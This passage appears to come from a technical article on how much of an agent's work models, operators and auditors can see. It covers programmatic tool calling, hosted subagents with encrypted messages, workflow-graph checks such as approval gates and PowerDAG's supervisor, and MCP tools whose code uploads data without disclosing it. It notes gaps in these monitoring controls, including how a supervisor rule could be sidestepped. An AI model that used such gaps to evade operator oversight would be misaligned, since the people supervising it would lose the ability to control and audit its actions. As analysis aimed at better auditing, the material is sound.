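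Pseudo-tools worked well in fixed workflows. Across 19 tasks, hand-written workflows averaged 64% correct at $0.70 per 100 examples, while an agent that chose its own order for the same tools averaged 56% at $1.66. The workflows are also fairly easy to understand because a person wrote down the order of steps.

Workflows written by a model were less predictable. On three tasks, the learning methods produced Python programs that did not use the supplied tools and instead found answers through pattern matching and search. Some had hundreds of steps. On a trip-planning task, one learned workflow got 97% correct without any model calls, compared with 21% for the hand-written workflow. Most of these programs also worked on new cases, so the shortcut was often an improvement. But a reviewer who assumed that the workflow used the supplied tools would misunderstand how it reached its answers. Kumar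 and colleagues acknowledge that such programs can undermine interpretability, and they leave the auditing of learned workflows and toolkits to further research.

### Scripts written by the model

In programmatic tool calling, the outer model writes a short program that calls the tools, and the program runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a manager who wants to know which team members went over their third-quarter travel budget. One tool lists a department's members, another returns one person's expenses, and a third returns the budget for a job level.

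With ordinary tool calls, the model gets a list of 20 people and requests each person's expenses. Each lookup returns 50 to 100 line items, such as flights and hotels. More than 2,000 items enter the conversation, and the model has to add them up as it reads. With programmatic tool calling, it writes a Python script that does the following:

1. Fetch the list of 20 people.
2. Fetch the budget for each job level on the list.
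3. Fetch everyone's expenses in parallel.
4. Add up each person's expenses and compare the total with their travel limit.
5. Print the name, spending and limit of anyone over the limit.

The model receives only the printed list, which has two or three names on it.

The developer's application still runs the three tools. As Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains, the script pauses whenever it calls one of them, and the API sends the application a tool request. The application runs the function and returns the result, which goes to the script and not to the model. Every request has a `caller` field. Its type is "direct" if the model made the request itself. If a script made it, the field also gives the identifier of that script's run. A simplified log of the travel question might begin like this:

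```
run_01   code_execution       (text of the script)
call_01  get_team_members     department=engineering   caller=run_01
call_02  get_budget_by_level  level=senior             caller=run_01
call_03  get_expenses         user=emp_123 quarter=Q3  caller=run_01
```

The response includes the script's text, so the operator has the procedure, every inner request and every result. An operator who saves all of this can rerun the script on the saved results to recover the sums it never printed. Like the parent link in a trace, the `caller` field shows only which run a call belongs to. Someone has to read the script to learn that the budget lookups depended on the job levels in the member list.

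The model also has more information than it would with a composite tool such as `report_sales`, which hides both the steps and the intermediate values. Because the model wrote the script, it has the steps, though not the intermediate values.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar feature that uses JavaScript. The response contains the program, each function call with the identifier of the program that made it, and the final output. OpenAI recommends direct calls when each result should influence the model's next decision. It also recommends them by default for actions that change data or need approval. Anthropic doesn't let scripts call its computer and browser control tools, or tools that come through its MCP connector.

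### Evidence for the savings

The travel question is an invented example, and its numbers are approximate. Twenty people with 50 to 100 items each would have 1,000 to 2,000 items in total, not more than 2,000.

Anthropic also reported that average use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens, a 37% reduction. Anthropic sells the feature and tested it internally, and its announcement did not give the number of tasks or how much the results varied. A reduction is easy to believe, but the exact percentage is weak evidence about other workloads.

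Anthropic's current documentation gives more informative figures, which are also internal. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, billed input tokens fell by about 38% and accuracy did not change. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies, scores stayed the same but costs rose by about 8%. Each turn in that benchmark needs only one or two calls in sequence, so a script saves little and adds some overhead.

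An Anthropic article about code execution with MCP gives the example of an agent that downloads a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer record in Salesforce. With direct calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, first as a result and then as an argument, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. With code execution, a script moves the transcript from one service to the other. The agent also finds its tools as files in a folder and opens only the definitions it needs.

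Anthropic puts the reduction at 98.7%, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but this illustrates a single task and no experiment is described. It attributes the reduction to loading only the necessary tool definitions, which hides none of the steps the agent took. The 98.7% therefore doesn't measure how many extra tokens it takes to keep intermediate steps visible.

### Errors in data the model never saw

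Anthropic's sample output for the travel question lists an employee named Alice, who spent 12,500 against a limit of 10,000. The sample script adds up every item that `get_expenses` returns, without checking what each one was for. If the tool returns all of a person's expenses, and 3,000 of Alice's total was for a laptop, then she would have spent 9,500 on travel and should not be on the list.

The model can't detect this mistake from the output, because the laptop never enters its context. A more careful script could have avoided the mistake, but the model would have had to account for the problem in advance. The operator could find the laptop easily, since the operator's own function returned that line item.

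Showing the model every item might not produce a better answer. The model might notice the laptop, but it would also have to add up about 2,000 amounts without a calculator. Anthropic says the model makes fewer errors when it writes code than when it handles many results in text, and reports that accuracy on an internal retrieval test rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. For this kind of task, a script probably removes more arithmetic errors than it introduces, but the errors that remain are harder for the model to catch.

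Failed calls can be hidden in the same way. If an expense lookup returns an error, the script can handle it without involving the model. A script that treats the error as an empty list would calculate that person's total as zero and omit them from the overspenders.

OpenAI advises developers to ask for the evidence behind a script's result as well as the result itself. In its inventory example, the program returns a product's shortage along with the units available (42) and requested (31), so the model can check that the shortage is zero. The travel script could likewise print the number of people checked, the number of failed lookups and each overspender's total by category. That would add a few dozen tokens and would probably have exposed the laptop.

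Sometimes the operator has a good reason to keep data from the model. In another example from Anthropic's MCP article, an agent copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce. The client program replaces names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the data reaches the model, then restores the real values when sending them to Salesforce. The operator's software handles all the data and can log every step, but the operator must then protect a log that contains personal details.

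### Tools on a vendor's servers

When the operator's application runs the tools, it has access to their inputs and outputs, whether or not the model does. When tools run on the vendor's servers, as Anthropic's web search does, the operator has only what the API returns. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes this as the call and its result.

A hosted tool can involve a script written by the model. In the February 2026 and later versions of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude can write and run code that filters search results before they reach its context. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* announced that filtering would be on by default when developers used the new tool with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. A developer could therefore add what looks like a simple search tool and also get code that filters out some of the results.

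The API returns many of these inner steps. According to Anthropic, a filtered search returns a result for the code that ran, and each nested search and its results carry a `caller` field. The operator gets each page's address, its title and when it was last updated. The page's content is encrypted, so the application can't read it but must send it back on later turns. The operator can read the passages that the answer cites, but has to visit the pages to see what else the search tool retrieved, and they may have changed since the search.

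The amount of detail that OpenAI's hosted tools return depends partly on the request. Developers can ask for the output of code that the model ran, the passages that a file search found and the sources that a web search consulted, which are otherwise left out of the record.

Vendors can host inner agents too. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a beta feature for GPT-5.6 models in which a root agent creates subagents on OpenAI's servers. The response lists each coordination action, such as `spawn_agent`, and the name of the agent involved. If a subagent calls one of the operator's functions, the operator's application still runs it. But OpenAI encrypts the messages between agents, including the task the root agent assigns. An operator could see that the root agent created a subagent named `reviewer` and which of the operator's functions `reviewer` called, but could not read its instructions.

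OpenAI's Agents API, in which OpenAI runs the whole agent loop, gives operators more detail. OpenAI's *Tracing* includes a recorded session in which a root agent and two subagents worked for 97 seconds. The trace has 11 spans for model responses and 10 for tool calls, each placed under the agent responsible, and operators can inspect the recorded inputs and outputs. The subagents used 124,511 of the session's 252,468 tokens, so a log of the root agent alone would have omitted about half the work, measured in tokens. OpenAI builds the trace after the turn ends, so operators can use it to investigate a step but not to stop one.

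Even this record has gaps. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for the Agents API warns that coordination entries can omit message content and that the event stream is not a full transcript of what the agents told one another. An application that loses its connection can retrieve completed work but not every intermediate event it missed. The API also does not report when it has cut off a command's output, according to OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, so an auditor can't tell whether the recorded output is complete.

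### Who sees the inner steps

Developers and vendors choose separately whether to hide data from the model and whether to hide steps from the operator. Programmatic tool calling keeps the expense items from the model but gives the operator all of them. OpenAI's hosted subagents can read their messages, but the operator can't. The token savings come from keeping data out of the model's context, so they are no reason to log less.

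In the table, "model" means the model that made the outer call. The last two columns depend heavily on the operator, who decides what the interface displays and which records to keep and share.

| Form | Model | Operator | End user | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as a tool, in the OpenAI Agents SDK | The final answer | Inner calls in the trace, and live if a handler is attached | Inner steps only if the application displays them | The trace, if the operator kept it with inputs and outputs |
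| Pseudo-tool | The result | The implementation and, if logged, the inner model call | Usually only the outer result | Needs the log and the implementation in use that day |
| Script written by the model | The script and what it prints | The script, every call to the operator's tools and every result | Inner calls only if the application displays them | Can rerun the script if the operator saved it with the results |
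| Anthropic's hosted web search with filtering | The filtered results | Searches, page addresses and titles, with page content encrypted | Usually the answer and its cited sources | The saved response, and pages that may have changed |
| Hosted subagents in OpenAI's Responses API | Messages it sends and receives | Coordination actions and calls to its own functions, with messages encrypted | Subagent activity only if the application displays it | The operator's saved record, without readable messages |

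## Workflow graphs checked before they run

When a model chooses the steps during a run, the operator learns about each step as it happens or afterwards. A workflow graph lists the steps in advance, so software can reject a faulty arrangement before any step reads data or uploads a file. The protection this gives depends on how detailed the graph is and which checks the software makes.

### Each call is a node

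Badmus and Pandey (2026), in *PowerDAG*, define a workflow graph for an AI agent that analyses electricity distribution grids:

```
G = (V, E)
V = {v1, ..., vm},   where vi = ti(φi)
E ⊆ V × V
```

V is the set of nodes and E the set of edges. Each node is one call to a tool *t* with arguments φ. An edge from one node to another means the first call must finish before the second starts. The graph must be acyclic, meaning no path along the edges leads back to its starting point.

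Each node is a call rather than a tool, so the sales graph contains `fetch_orders` with the arguments "Europe" and "2026-Q3". A report comparing Europe with Asia would have two `fetch_orders` nodes, each with its own orders as output. If the two calls shared a node, nobody could tell from the graph which orders went where.

Giving each call its own node also prevents false cycles. For example, the company might fetch the exchange rate again after the conversion to confirm that it has not been revised. If the graph had only one node per tool, the path would form a cycle from `fetch_rate` to `convert_and_sum` and back to `fetch_rate`. Separate nodes for each call make it a chain of three. Both rate calls have the same arguments, so each node also needs its own identifier.

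PowerDAG's edges record only the required order of steps. In *Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed*, an edge also connects a named output of one step to a named input of the next. Some workflows need both kinds of edge. For example, a grid simulator has to load a network before solving it, even if the loading call returns nothing that the solving call takes as an argument.

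### Checking the sales graph

To validate the sales graph, the software needs a registry that describes each tool. The entries might look like this:

| Tool | Version | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_orders` | 1.2 | region, quarter | orders in euros |
| `drop_incomplete` | 2.0 | orders in euros | complete orders in euros |
| `fetch_rate` | 1.1 | quarter | dollars per euro |
| `convert_and_sum` | 1.4 | complete orders in euros, dollars per euro | total in dollars |
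| `write_rate_note` | 1.0 | dollars per euro | text |
| `publish` | 3.1 | total in dollars, text | confirmation |

The software first checks that the registry contains the stated version of every tool in the graph. If a developer released version 2.1 of `drop_incomplete`, a graph that specifies version 2.0 would either run the old code or fail this check, rather than silently run the new code.

Next, it compares the types at the two ends of each edge. `fetch_rate` returns dollars per euro and `convert_and_sum` takes dollars per euro, so that edge passes. The check can miss errors if the types are too general. If the registry described both as "number", a tool that returned euros per dollar would pass too. The rate would then be 0.909 instead of 1.10, and the total would be about $83,600 instead of $101,200.

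To look for cycles, the software tries to put the nodes in an order that respects every edge, which computer scientists call a topological sort. It counts the incoming edges of each node, takes a node that has none, removes that node's outgoing edges and repeats:

```
take fetch_orders      frees drop_incomplete
take fetch_rate        frees write_rate_note
take drop_incomplete   frees convert_and_sum
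take convert_and_sum
take write_rate_note   frees publish
take publish           all six nodes placed: no cycle
```

This is one of nine valid sequences, since the rate and the note don't depend on the orders. Now suppose the company's bank offers better rates for larger amounts, so a developer adds an edge that sends the total from `convert_and_sum` to `fetch_rate`. The sort would place `fetch_orders` and `drop_incomplete` and then stop because the rate and the total would depend on each other, so the software would reject the graph.

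Preconditions are facts that must hold before a step starts. Both `fetch_orders` and `fetch_rate` might require that the quarter has ended, which the software can confirm from the calendar on 5 October. Other conditions depend on data that a step has not yet fetched. For example, the software can apply a rule that at most 2% of orders may lack a shipping date only after `fetch_orders` returns. In the October run, 80 of 1,000 orders (8%) lacked one, so the rule would have stopped the run before it published anything.

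The last check concerns approvals. If the company requires a person's approval before any upload to a shared folder, every path to `publish` must pass through an approval step. The original six-node graph has no such step, so the software rejects it:

```
tools and versions   ok      6 of 6 found
types on edges       ok      6 of 6 match
cycles               ok      none
preconditions        ok      2026-Q3 has ended
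approvals            FAIL    publish is reachable without approve_upload
                             fetch_orders -> drop_incomplete ->
                             convert_and_sum -> publish
result               graph rejected, no step run
```

The developer can repair the graph by sending the total and the note to a new step, `approve_upload`, which passes them to `publish` once a person agrees. To check the repair, the software can delete `approve_upload` from the graph and look for a path from a starting node to `publish`. If it finds one, the approval can be bypassed. This test would also catch a later edit that added, for example, a shortcut for totals under $50,000.

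The check works only if someone has marked `publish` in the registry as a step that needs approval. If it were listed there as a harmless formatting tool, the six-node graph would pass.

### PoSyMed and GraphFlow

Each node in a PoSyMed workflow graph refers to a published version of a tool, and neither that version nor the software image that runs it can change after publication. Before a run, the platform checks the graph's structure, whether connected inputs and outputs are compatible, and whether the graph can run. A language model may suggest the next tool or its settings, but if a required setting is missing, the assistant stops and asks the user.

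In the evaluation, all 20 tools completed the platform's full process, from building to returning results. Ten workflows also ran in the expected order, including ones that split data into branches and merged them again. These workflows were meant to work, so the results show that the platform can run valid graphs but do not measure how many faulty graphs it would reject.

On 120 questions, the assistant's final answers scored consistently high with all four models tested, but how closely its tool calls matched the expected sequence varied much more. The assistant sometimes skipped a step, such as fetching or analysing data, and still gave an acceptable answer. A record of the steps is useful because someone reading only the answer would not know which ones the assistant had skipped.

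Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026), in *GraphFlow*, propose stricter checks based on contracts. In their design, each step declares what it requires before it starts and what it ensures when it finishes. For every edge from a step *u* to a step *v*, the software must prove that

```
Ensures_u  =>  Requires_v
```

For example, `drop_incomplete` could guarantee that every order has a shipping date, and `convert_and_sum` could require that guarantee. If a developer connected `fetch_orders` directly to `convert_and_sum`, the proof would fail, even if the registry gave raw and cleaned orders the same type. The rule as written suits a simple chain better than a step with several inputs. `fetch_rate` can guarantee a rate but not complete orders, so the software would have to combine the guarantees of both steps that feed `convert_and_sum`.

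Most of this checking did not yet exist when the authors described it in January 2026. They had built the diagram language, an engine that runs diagrams and logs events, and monitoring dashboards. They had specified the contract checks along edges, the formal semantics and the proof requirement for admitting a workflow to the shared library, but these were still in development. The proofs would cover only diagrams without cycles or parallel branches, so diagrams with retry loops could run but would have no proof.

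The paper's clinical results therefore come from a prototype that lacked the verified part. During 2025, three clinics ran 8,728 workflows for patients who might need cognitive testing, and 97.08% completed. The completion rate was 98.96% at a telemedicine practice, 100% at a small family practice and 88.90% at a clinic within a larger organization.

The prototype counted a run as complete if the call to create the first order in the clinic's electronic health record system succeeded. The completion rate therefore doesn't cover later steps, such as the patient's test or the doctor's decision. Morris and colleagues attribute no failures to the structure of the diagrams, but a structural fault in a later step might not have shown up in these figures.

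Most of the recorded failures came from missing permissions or from duplicated and deleted patient records. Software could check for some of these problems as preconditions before it starts a workflow. For example, checking whether a doctor is allowed to place orders in a department might have prevented some of the 182 failures at the clinic in the larger organization.

### Checking one call at a time in PowerDAG

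PowerDAG's model builds its graph during the run instead of submitting a complete one. It proposes one call, reads the result and then proposes the next. A supervisor, which is ordinary code and not a model, checks each call before it runs.

Badmus and Pandey designed the supervisor for errors that produce no error message. If an agent skips the step that updates the network and goes straight to the power-flow solver, the solver reports success but works on the wrong network. The supervisor's rule for a tool *n* is

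```
required(n)  ⊆  executed
```

where `required(n)` is the set of tools that must run before *n*, and `executed` is the set that has already run. If a required tool is missing from `executed`, the supervisor blocks the call and tells the model which tool to call first. Nothing needs undoing, because the blocked call never ran.

A single rule removes many possible workflows. With two tools, A and B, each used at most once, there are six possible graphs: neither tool, A alone, B alone, both in no fixed order, A before B, and B before A. If B requires A, only three remain: neither tool, A alone, and A before B.

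The authors extracted candidate rules from workflows that experts had written, and an expert checked the candidates against the tools' documentation. The resulting 112 rules cover 94 of the 108 tools. The supervisor lets calls to the other 14 through.

The test used 150 tasks on four real grid networks in Vermont. The authors ran each task once with every combination of ten models and six agent designs, for 9,000 runs. A run succeeded if the agent made all the calls in the expert workflow, with compatible arguments and in a valid order. The table gives success rates for three of the models. "Examples" means the agent received similar expert workflows to follow.

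| Design | GPT-5.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent loop (ReAct) | 77.3% | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| With examples | 92.7% | 66.0% | 9.3% |
| With supervisor | 96.0% | 68.7% | 6.0% |
| With both | 98.0% | 89.3% | 12.7% |

The supervisor alone raised GPT-5.5's success rate by almost 19 percentage points. Adding examples to the supervisor solved only three more tasks, which could be chance because each task was run only once. For Gemma, a mid-sized model, the supervisor and examples together helped much more than either alone. The smallest model failed most tasks with every design, so blocking wrong calls is not enough if the model cannot find the right ones.

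With GPT-5.5 and the full system, 98.0% of runs succeeded, but only 47.3% matched the expert workflow, even allowing for harmless changes in order. The success measure permits extra calls that only read data. An auditor who expected every run to follow the expert workflow would have found discrepancies in more than half of them.

In an audit, the supervisor allowed all 1,034 valid calls and blocked all 1,393 constructed violations. This shows that it applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are complete. The rule as written also has a gap, because it tracks which tools have run and a tool never leaves the `executed` set. An agent could update one network, load another and call the solver, and the supervisor would still treat the update as done.

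The authors report that only 8 of the 1,178 runs with a supervisor warning failed, but this count probably covers only failures in which the model ignored the warning. The success rates imply that about 376 of the full system's 1,500 runs failed. Only about 320 runs had no warning, so at least 50 of the failed runs must have had one.

### Bugs in existing agent workflows

PowerDAG's rules apply to a single field. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for faults that recur across many kinds of agent workflow. They collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks (software libraries for building such workflows) and classified 783 as workflow bugs.

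Only about a quarter of these bugs, such as a route to a step that does not exist, were visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depended on how the steps behave. For example, in NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, several steps summarized parts of a batch in parallel and wrote to the same list. The developers had not specified how to merge the results, so one summary could overwrite another or the run could crash. The nodes and edges were all correct, and the fault appeared only with batches large enough to need parallel work.

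The paper's analyser, APSIS, adds this kind of information to the graph. It records which inputs are mandatory, which steps write to shared data, how the framework merges those writes and what role each step has. Twelve detectors then search the graph for known faults, including mismatched types, required inputs with nothing connected, and coordinating agents that hold tools they should not have.

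APSIS allows loops, because many agent workflows need them, but it checks for loops without a valid exit. The APSIS paper describes a research workflow in which a verification step always sent the work back to an analysis step, running up a bill of $47,000. The framework had accepted the graph, and each step was well formed.

The main test used 135 bugs from six frameworks, each with a faulty workflow and the maintainers' fixed version. APSIS flagged 84% of the faulty workflows and 8% of the fixed ones, usually in under a second. A version of APSIS that checked only structure found 50% of the bugs. Three language models acting as reviewers found 77% to 88%, but also flagged 49% to 67% of the fixed workflows.

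The frameworks' own validators caught none of the 135 bugs. This understates their performance, because developers rarely report mistakes that a validator has already stopped. The study also included only bugs that leave a trace in the graph before it runs, which favours this kind of tool.

Half of the workflows in the test were faulty, and 91% of APSIS's warnings were correct. That share would probably be lower in everyday use, because fewer workflows would be faulty. If 100 of 1,000 workflows had a bug and APSIS's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 84 of the faulty workflows and 72 of the 900 sound ones, so only 54% of its warnings would be correct. That may still be acceptable for a check that takes a second, as long as developers keep reading the warnings.

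The strongest evidence comes from outside the test, where APSIS found 36 previously unreported bugs across more than 40 active open-source projects. Maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. In one project, the workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer, which is the same kind of fault as an upload that bypasses `approve_upload`.

The four systems make different checks. In the table, "specified" marks checks that GraphFlow's authors had designed but not finished building.

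| Check | PoSyMed | GraphFlow | PowerDAG | APSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Published, fixed versions | Approved workflows from a library | Tool names | Routes lead to existing steps |
| Types on edges | Yes | Specified | Not in the supervisor's rules | Yes |
| Cycles | Not allowed | Not allowed in verified diagrams (specified) | Does not arise, as calls run one at a time | Loops must have an exit |
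| Preconditions | Inputs and settings fit the tool | Contracts (specified) | Required tools have run | Mandatory inputs have a source |
| Approvals | The user decides what to run | Human steps appear in the diagram | Not in the supervisor's rules | Misplaced approval steps |

### The data each step received

The sales graph shows that `write_rate_note` receives only the exchange rate, so the note should not depend on the region. But this is true only if the software enforces that limit. If a language model writes the note with the whole conversation in its context, it may also have the orders and the total, and could mention European sales. The graph would still show the correct order of steps, but it would omit some of what influenced the note.

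In *NormCode*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2025) base a planning language on this distinction. They argue that graph-based workflow frameworks such as LangGraph show the order of steps but often leave the flow of data implicit. If step 7 of 10 gives a strange result, a developer can find that step in the graph but not necessarily the text the model received.

In NormCode, each step declares its inputs and receives nothing else. If an early step summarizes a contract and a later step takes only the summary, the later step has no access to the contract. The system passes large files as short references and loads the contents only for a step that needs them. It keeps model calls separate from operations that only group, select or loop over data. Each step has an address such as 1.3.2, and the log stores its inputs and outputs, so an auditor can look up what a given model call received.

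The compiler checks that a plan has the necessary structure and that every step has its resources. It does not check whether the plan will achieve its purpose, and it leaves cycles for the program that runs the plan to detect.

The evidence for NormCode is two demonstrations. In one, the system ran its own compiler as a plan of about 50 steps. In the other, a plan of about 25 steps added numbers of up to 150 digits without error. The plan produced Python code that did the arithmetic, so the perfect score does not show that isolating the inputs makes a language model reason better. Guan and colleagues leave comparisons with other frameworks to future work.

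Isolation has drawbacks. The authors estimate that a three-step workflow needs 10 lines in Python and 30 in NormCode, and they advise against using NormCode for quick prototypes, simple question answering or real-time applications. Isolation can also keep useful information from a model. For example, a model that received only the exchange rate could not notice that the total looked too low.

### Nodes that contain other steps

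A graph does not show the steps inside each node. If a developer registered `report_sales` as a single tool, a graph with only that node would pass the checks on tools, types and cycles, but the six steps would still be hidden.

Shanghooshabad (2026) proposes in *FAOPs* that the smallest node in a workflow graph should be a step that performs at most one operation on anything outside itself, such as one database query, one web request or one model call. If a step performs several, the developer replaces it with a sequence of steps that each perform one, in the same order and on the same data. The workflow gives the same result, but the company can test, restrict and log each operation separately.

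Under this rule, `report_sales` would have to be split into separate nodes, because it queries a database, looks up a rate and uploads files. The upload would then be visible, and the approval check could find it.

However, the dropped orders might stay hidden. The rule does not limit calculations that only turn inputs into outputs, and Shanghooshabad gives filtering records as an example. A developer could therefore combine `drop_incomplete` and `convert_and_sum` in one node that takes 1,000 orders and returns $101,200. To expose the filter, the company would need another rule, such as one requiring a separate node for any step that discards records.

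The rule also can't reveal the steps inside another company's software, so a call to a remote service counts as one operation, whatever the service does internally. Shanghooshabad allows a hosted service that both searches documents and writes an answer to count as a single operation with its own label. The label at least tells the reader that the node contains more than a simple lookup.

Within the company's own software, nesting can combine the convenience of a composite tool with the detail of a graph. GraphFlow lets a node contain another diagram. In Shanghooshabad's system, a workflow can call other registered workflows but cannot call itself, even indirectly, so expanding every call produces a finite set of basic steps. A manager reading the company's annual report workflow could see four `report_sales` nodes, one for each quarter, and an auditor could open any of them to see the six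 steps.

Nesting one workflow graph inside another introduces new faults. Chen and colleagues found workflows in which the outer graph never supplied an input that the inner graph needed. Each graph looked correct separately, so the software had to check them together.

### Valid graphs and wrong answers

The repaired sales graph passes every check and still reports $101,200. Validation, like a log, cannot show whether it was right to leave out the 80 orders, and neither can contracts. If the person who wrote the contract also believed that incomplete orders should not count, the software would prove that the workflow follows the contract, even though the contract's rule is wrong. Morris and colleagues list incorrect specifications among the limits of their design.

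The graph does name `drop_incomplete`, so a reviewer can object to it. Validating the graph does not show whether people find faults more easily with such a record, which would have to be tested empirically.

Much simpler workflows can also produce output that is valid but incorrect. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of getting structured output from a language model. Each method was run three times on each of 300 business tasks, such as extracting fields from invoices and writing database queries, for a total of 5,400 runs with GPT-4o mini. Software checked whether each output had the required fields and types, and separately scored its content.

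On the extraction tasks, 642 of the 1,194 outputs with a valid form scored below a nearly perfect content threshold. For summaries, only 9 of 737 valid outputs did. The threshold was strict, and the authors treat outputs below it as possible errors that a person still has to confirm. Even so, a valid form was weak evidence that an extracted record was correct.

### Tasks that need more or less than a fixed graph

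Fixed graphs suit recurring tasks such as the quarterly report much better than open-ended questions. If a manager asks why European sales fell, the agent may need to look at returns, prices or a lost customer, depending on what it finds first. A graph that covered every possibility would be too large to review, and a small one would probably omit the real cause.

One answer is to let the agent propose a graph during the run. In GraphFlow's design, an agent can select an approved diagram, fill in its inputs or suggest a limited edit, but the engine carries out the steps. Shanghooshabad's system has a planning step that selects existing workflows or generates a new one. For the question about European sales, the agent could propose a three-step graph that compares sales by country, wait for the software to check it, and use the result to propose the next graph.

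This preserves the checks on types, cycles and approvals but weakens human review, since people are unlikely to study dozens of small graphs in an afternoon as carefully as one quarterly workflow. The company could let the agent run read-only graphs without review and require human review for any graph that changes or sends something.

PowerDAG takes another approach by checking each call separately, and its results suggest that this can work well with a capable model. But checking one call at a time cannot reveal a problem several steps ahead. The supervisor would let an agent spend an hour preparing an analysis before blocking the final step, while a check of the whole graph would have rejected the workflow at the start.

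Other tasks need no graph. To turn an invoice into a record with five fields, a developer can make one model call and check the output against a schema. Shapiro and colleagues consider a graph excessive when the only goal is a single validated object. In their comparison, a LangGraph version had an average quality score of 0.940, and a version built with PydanticAI, a library for validated output, scored 0.935. But the LangGraph version only wrapped one model call in a retry loop, so the result does not show how graphs perform on tasks with many steps.

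One doubtful figure in the same study suggests that developers need some framework. Using the model provider's own library alone gave valid output in only 38.8% of runs, but in a smaller follow-up test the same method gave valid output every time. In the main test, which repeated each task three times, the method's rate was exactly one third on three of the five kinds of task. This would happen if two of the three repeats had failed for a technical reason.

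A schema also covers only what a tool returns. `report_sales` uploads files as well as returning a total, and no schema could confirm that someone approved the upload first.

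## When a tool's description and its code disagree

The steps inside `report_sales` are hidden from the model and no schema covers the upload, so only the tool's description could disclose it. The description mentions neither the upload nor the excluded orders, and MCP has no built-in check that a description matches the tool's code.

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in China compared the descriptions of thousands of published tools with their source code to measure how often the two disagree.

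### Claimed and actual behaviour

The study treats a tool as a pair (D, C). D is everything about the tool that the model receives, namely its name, input schema and description. C is the code. From each, the authors derive the tool's functionality, written Φ, and its effects on its surroundings, written Ψ. Functionality is the task the tool performs, such as looking up a forecast. Effects include writing a file or sending data elsewhere. A tool is inconsistent if

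```
Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act    or    Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim
```

where "claim" marks what D conveys, "act" marks what C does, and ⊈ means "is not contained in". Functionality has to match in both directions, so claiming too much is as much a fault as claiming too little. Effects only have to stay within what the description discloses. A tool that warns of an upload and then makes none would satisfy the condition on effects.

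The paper's opening example is a weather tool that is described as a simple query. The code returns the weather, but it also stores the city in a local usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query through an analytics event. The tool has no claimed effects but three actual ones, so it is inconsistent. Its developer may have had a harmless reason, such as improving later recommendations, but someone who checks the weather before a confidential trip would not know that the tool had recorded the destination.

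In `report_sales`, the upload is an undeclared side effect of the same kind. The excluded orders fall under functionality instead, because the tool is described as reporting total sales but its code adds up only orders with a shipping date. Whether that is a mismatch depends on what the company means by "total sales".

A description can meet this standard without listing any steps. The description of `report_sales`, for example, can omit that the tool fetches orders before it converts them. Consistency is therefore a weaker property than transparency, because it covers a tool's purpose and effects but not the order of its steps or the values passed between them.

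Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven types, which the table illustrates with a tool that searches local files by name. To test their checker, they took 280 consistent tools and used a language model and a human reviewer to make an inconsistent version of each, 40 for every type. The last column shows how many the checker caught.

| Type | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | The code also searches cloud storage | 38 of 40 |
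| Overclaimed functionality | The description includes cloud files, but the code searches only local ones | 40 of 40 |
| Misclaimed functionality | The code deletes the file | 40 of 40 |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description is only "Process local files" | 26 of 40 |
| Resource overconsumption | The code first indexes the whole disk | 40 of 40 |
| State mutation | The code changes the folder's permissions so that anyone can write to it | 39 of 40 |
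| Data leakage | The code uploads the search terms to a remote server | 40 of 40 |

### Two opposite prompts and an arbiter

The checker, DCIChecker, first finds the code that belongs to a tool. It starts at the entry function, which runs when the tool is called, and follows calls into the project's other functions to a depth of three. For `report_sales`, the entry function would be the first layer, `publish` the second, and a helper that sends the file the third. The checker skips common utilities, such as logging and arithmetic functions. It separately lists sensitive operations, including network requests and reads of stored credentials, along with any arguments whose values are set in the code.

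Tracing a tool's code through three layers of functions is usually enough. In the paper's analysis of 9,975 tools, 63% used no project code beyond the entry function and 21% stopped at the second layer. The remaining 15% reached the third layer, where the tracing stopped, but only 4.7% of the calls from there went to more of the project's own code. Most of the others went to outside libraries or Python's built-in functions.

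A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the collected code twice. The direct prompt gives it the role of a specialist in finding consistent pairs, and the reverse prompt gives it the role of a specialist in finding inconsistent ones. If the model gives the same label both times, including the same type of inconsistency, the checker accepts it. If not, the model receives both explanations in a third prompt and decides between them.

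The wording of the prompt strongly affects the verdict. The authors hand-labelled 400 real pairs, of which 197 were inconsistent. The direct prompt alone found 93 of these. The reverse prompt found all 197 but also flagged 53 of the 203 consistent pairs. The full procedure found 192 and wrongly flagged 8 consistent pairs. For 153 of the 400 pairs, the initial verdict depended on the wording, so the procedure needed arbitration.

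The arbitration prompt also makes the test more lenient than the formula. The formula counts nearly any undisclosed effect, but under the prompt, the model separates significant violations from trivial ones. For example, a tool that looks up a user's profile might also update the time of last access without disclosing it. The tool is inconsistent under the formula, but the model might reasonably dismiss the mismatch as trivial. The study's counts therefore include only mismatches that a language model judged meaningful.

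### One tool in nine

The authors extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. Of the tools, 2,170 had no description. A likely cause is that the Python development kit can take the description from the comment at the top of a function, so a developer who writes no comment publishes a blank description without noticing.

That left 17,030 usable pairs, and the checker flagged 1,907 of them as inconsistent. The paper's headline figure of 9.93% is the share of all 19,200 tools. The share of usable pairs, 11.2%, is more informative because the checker could not flag a tool with no description.

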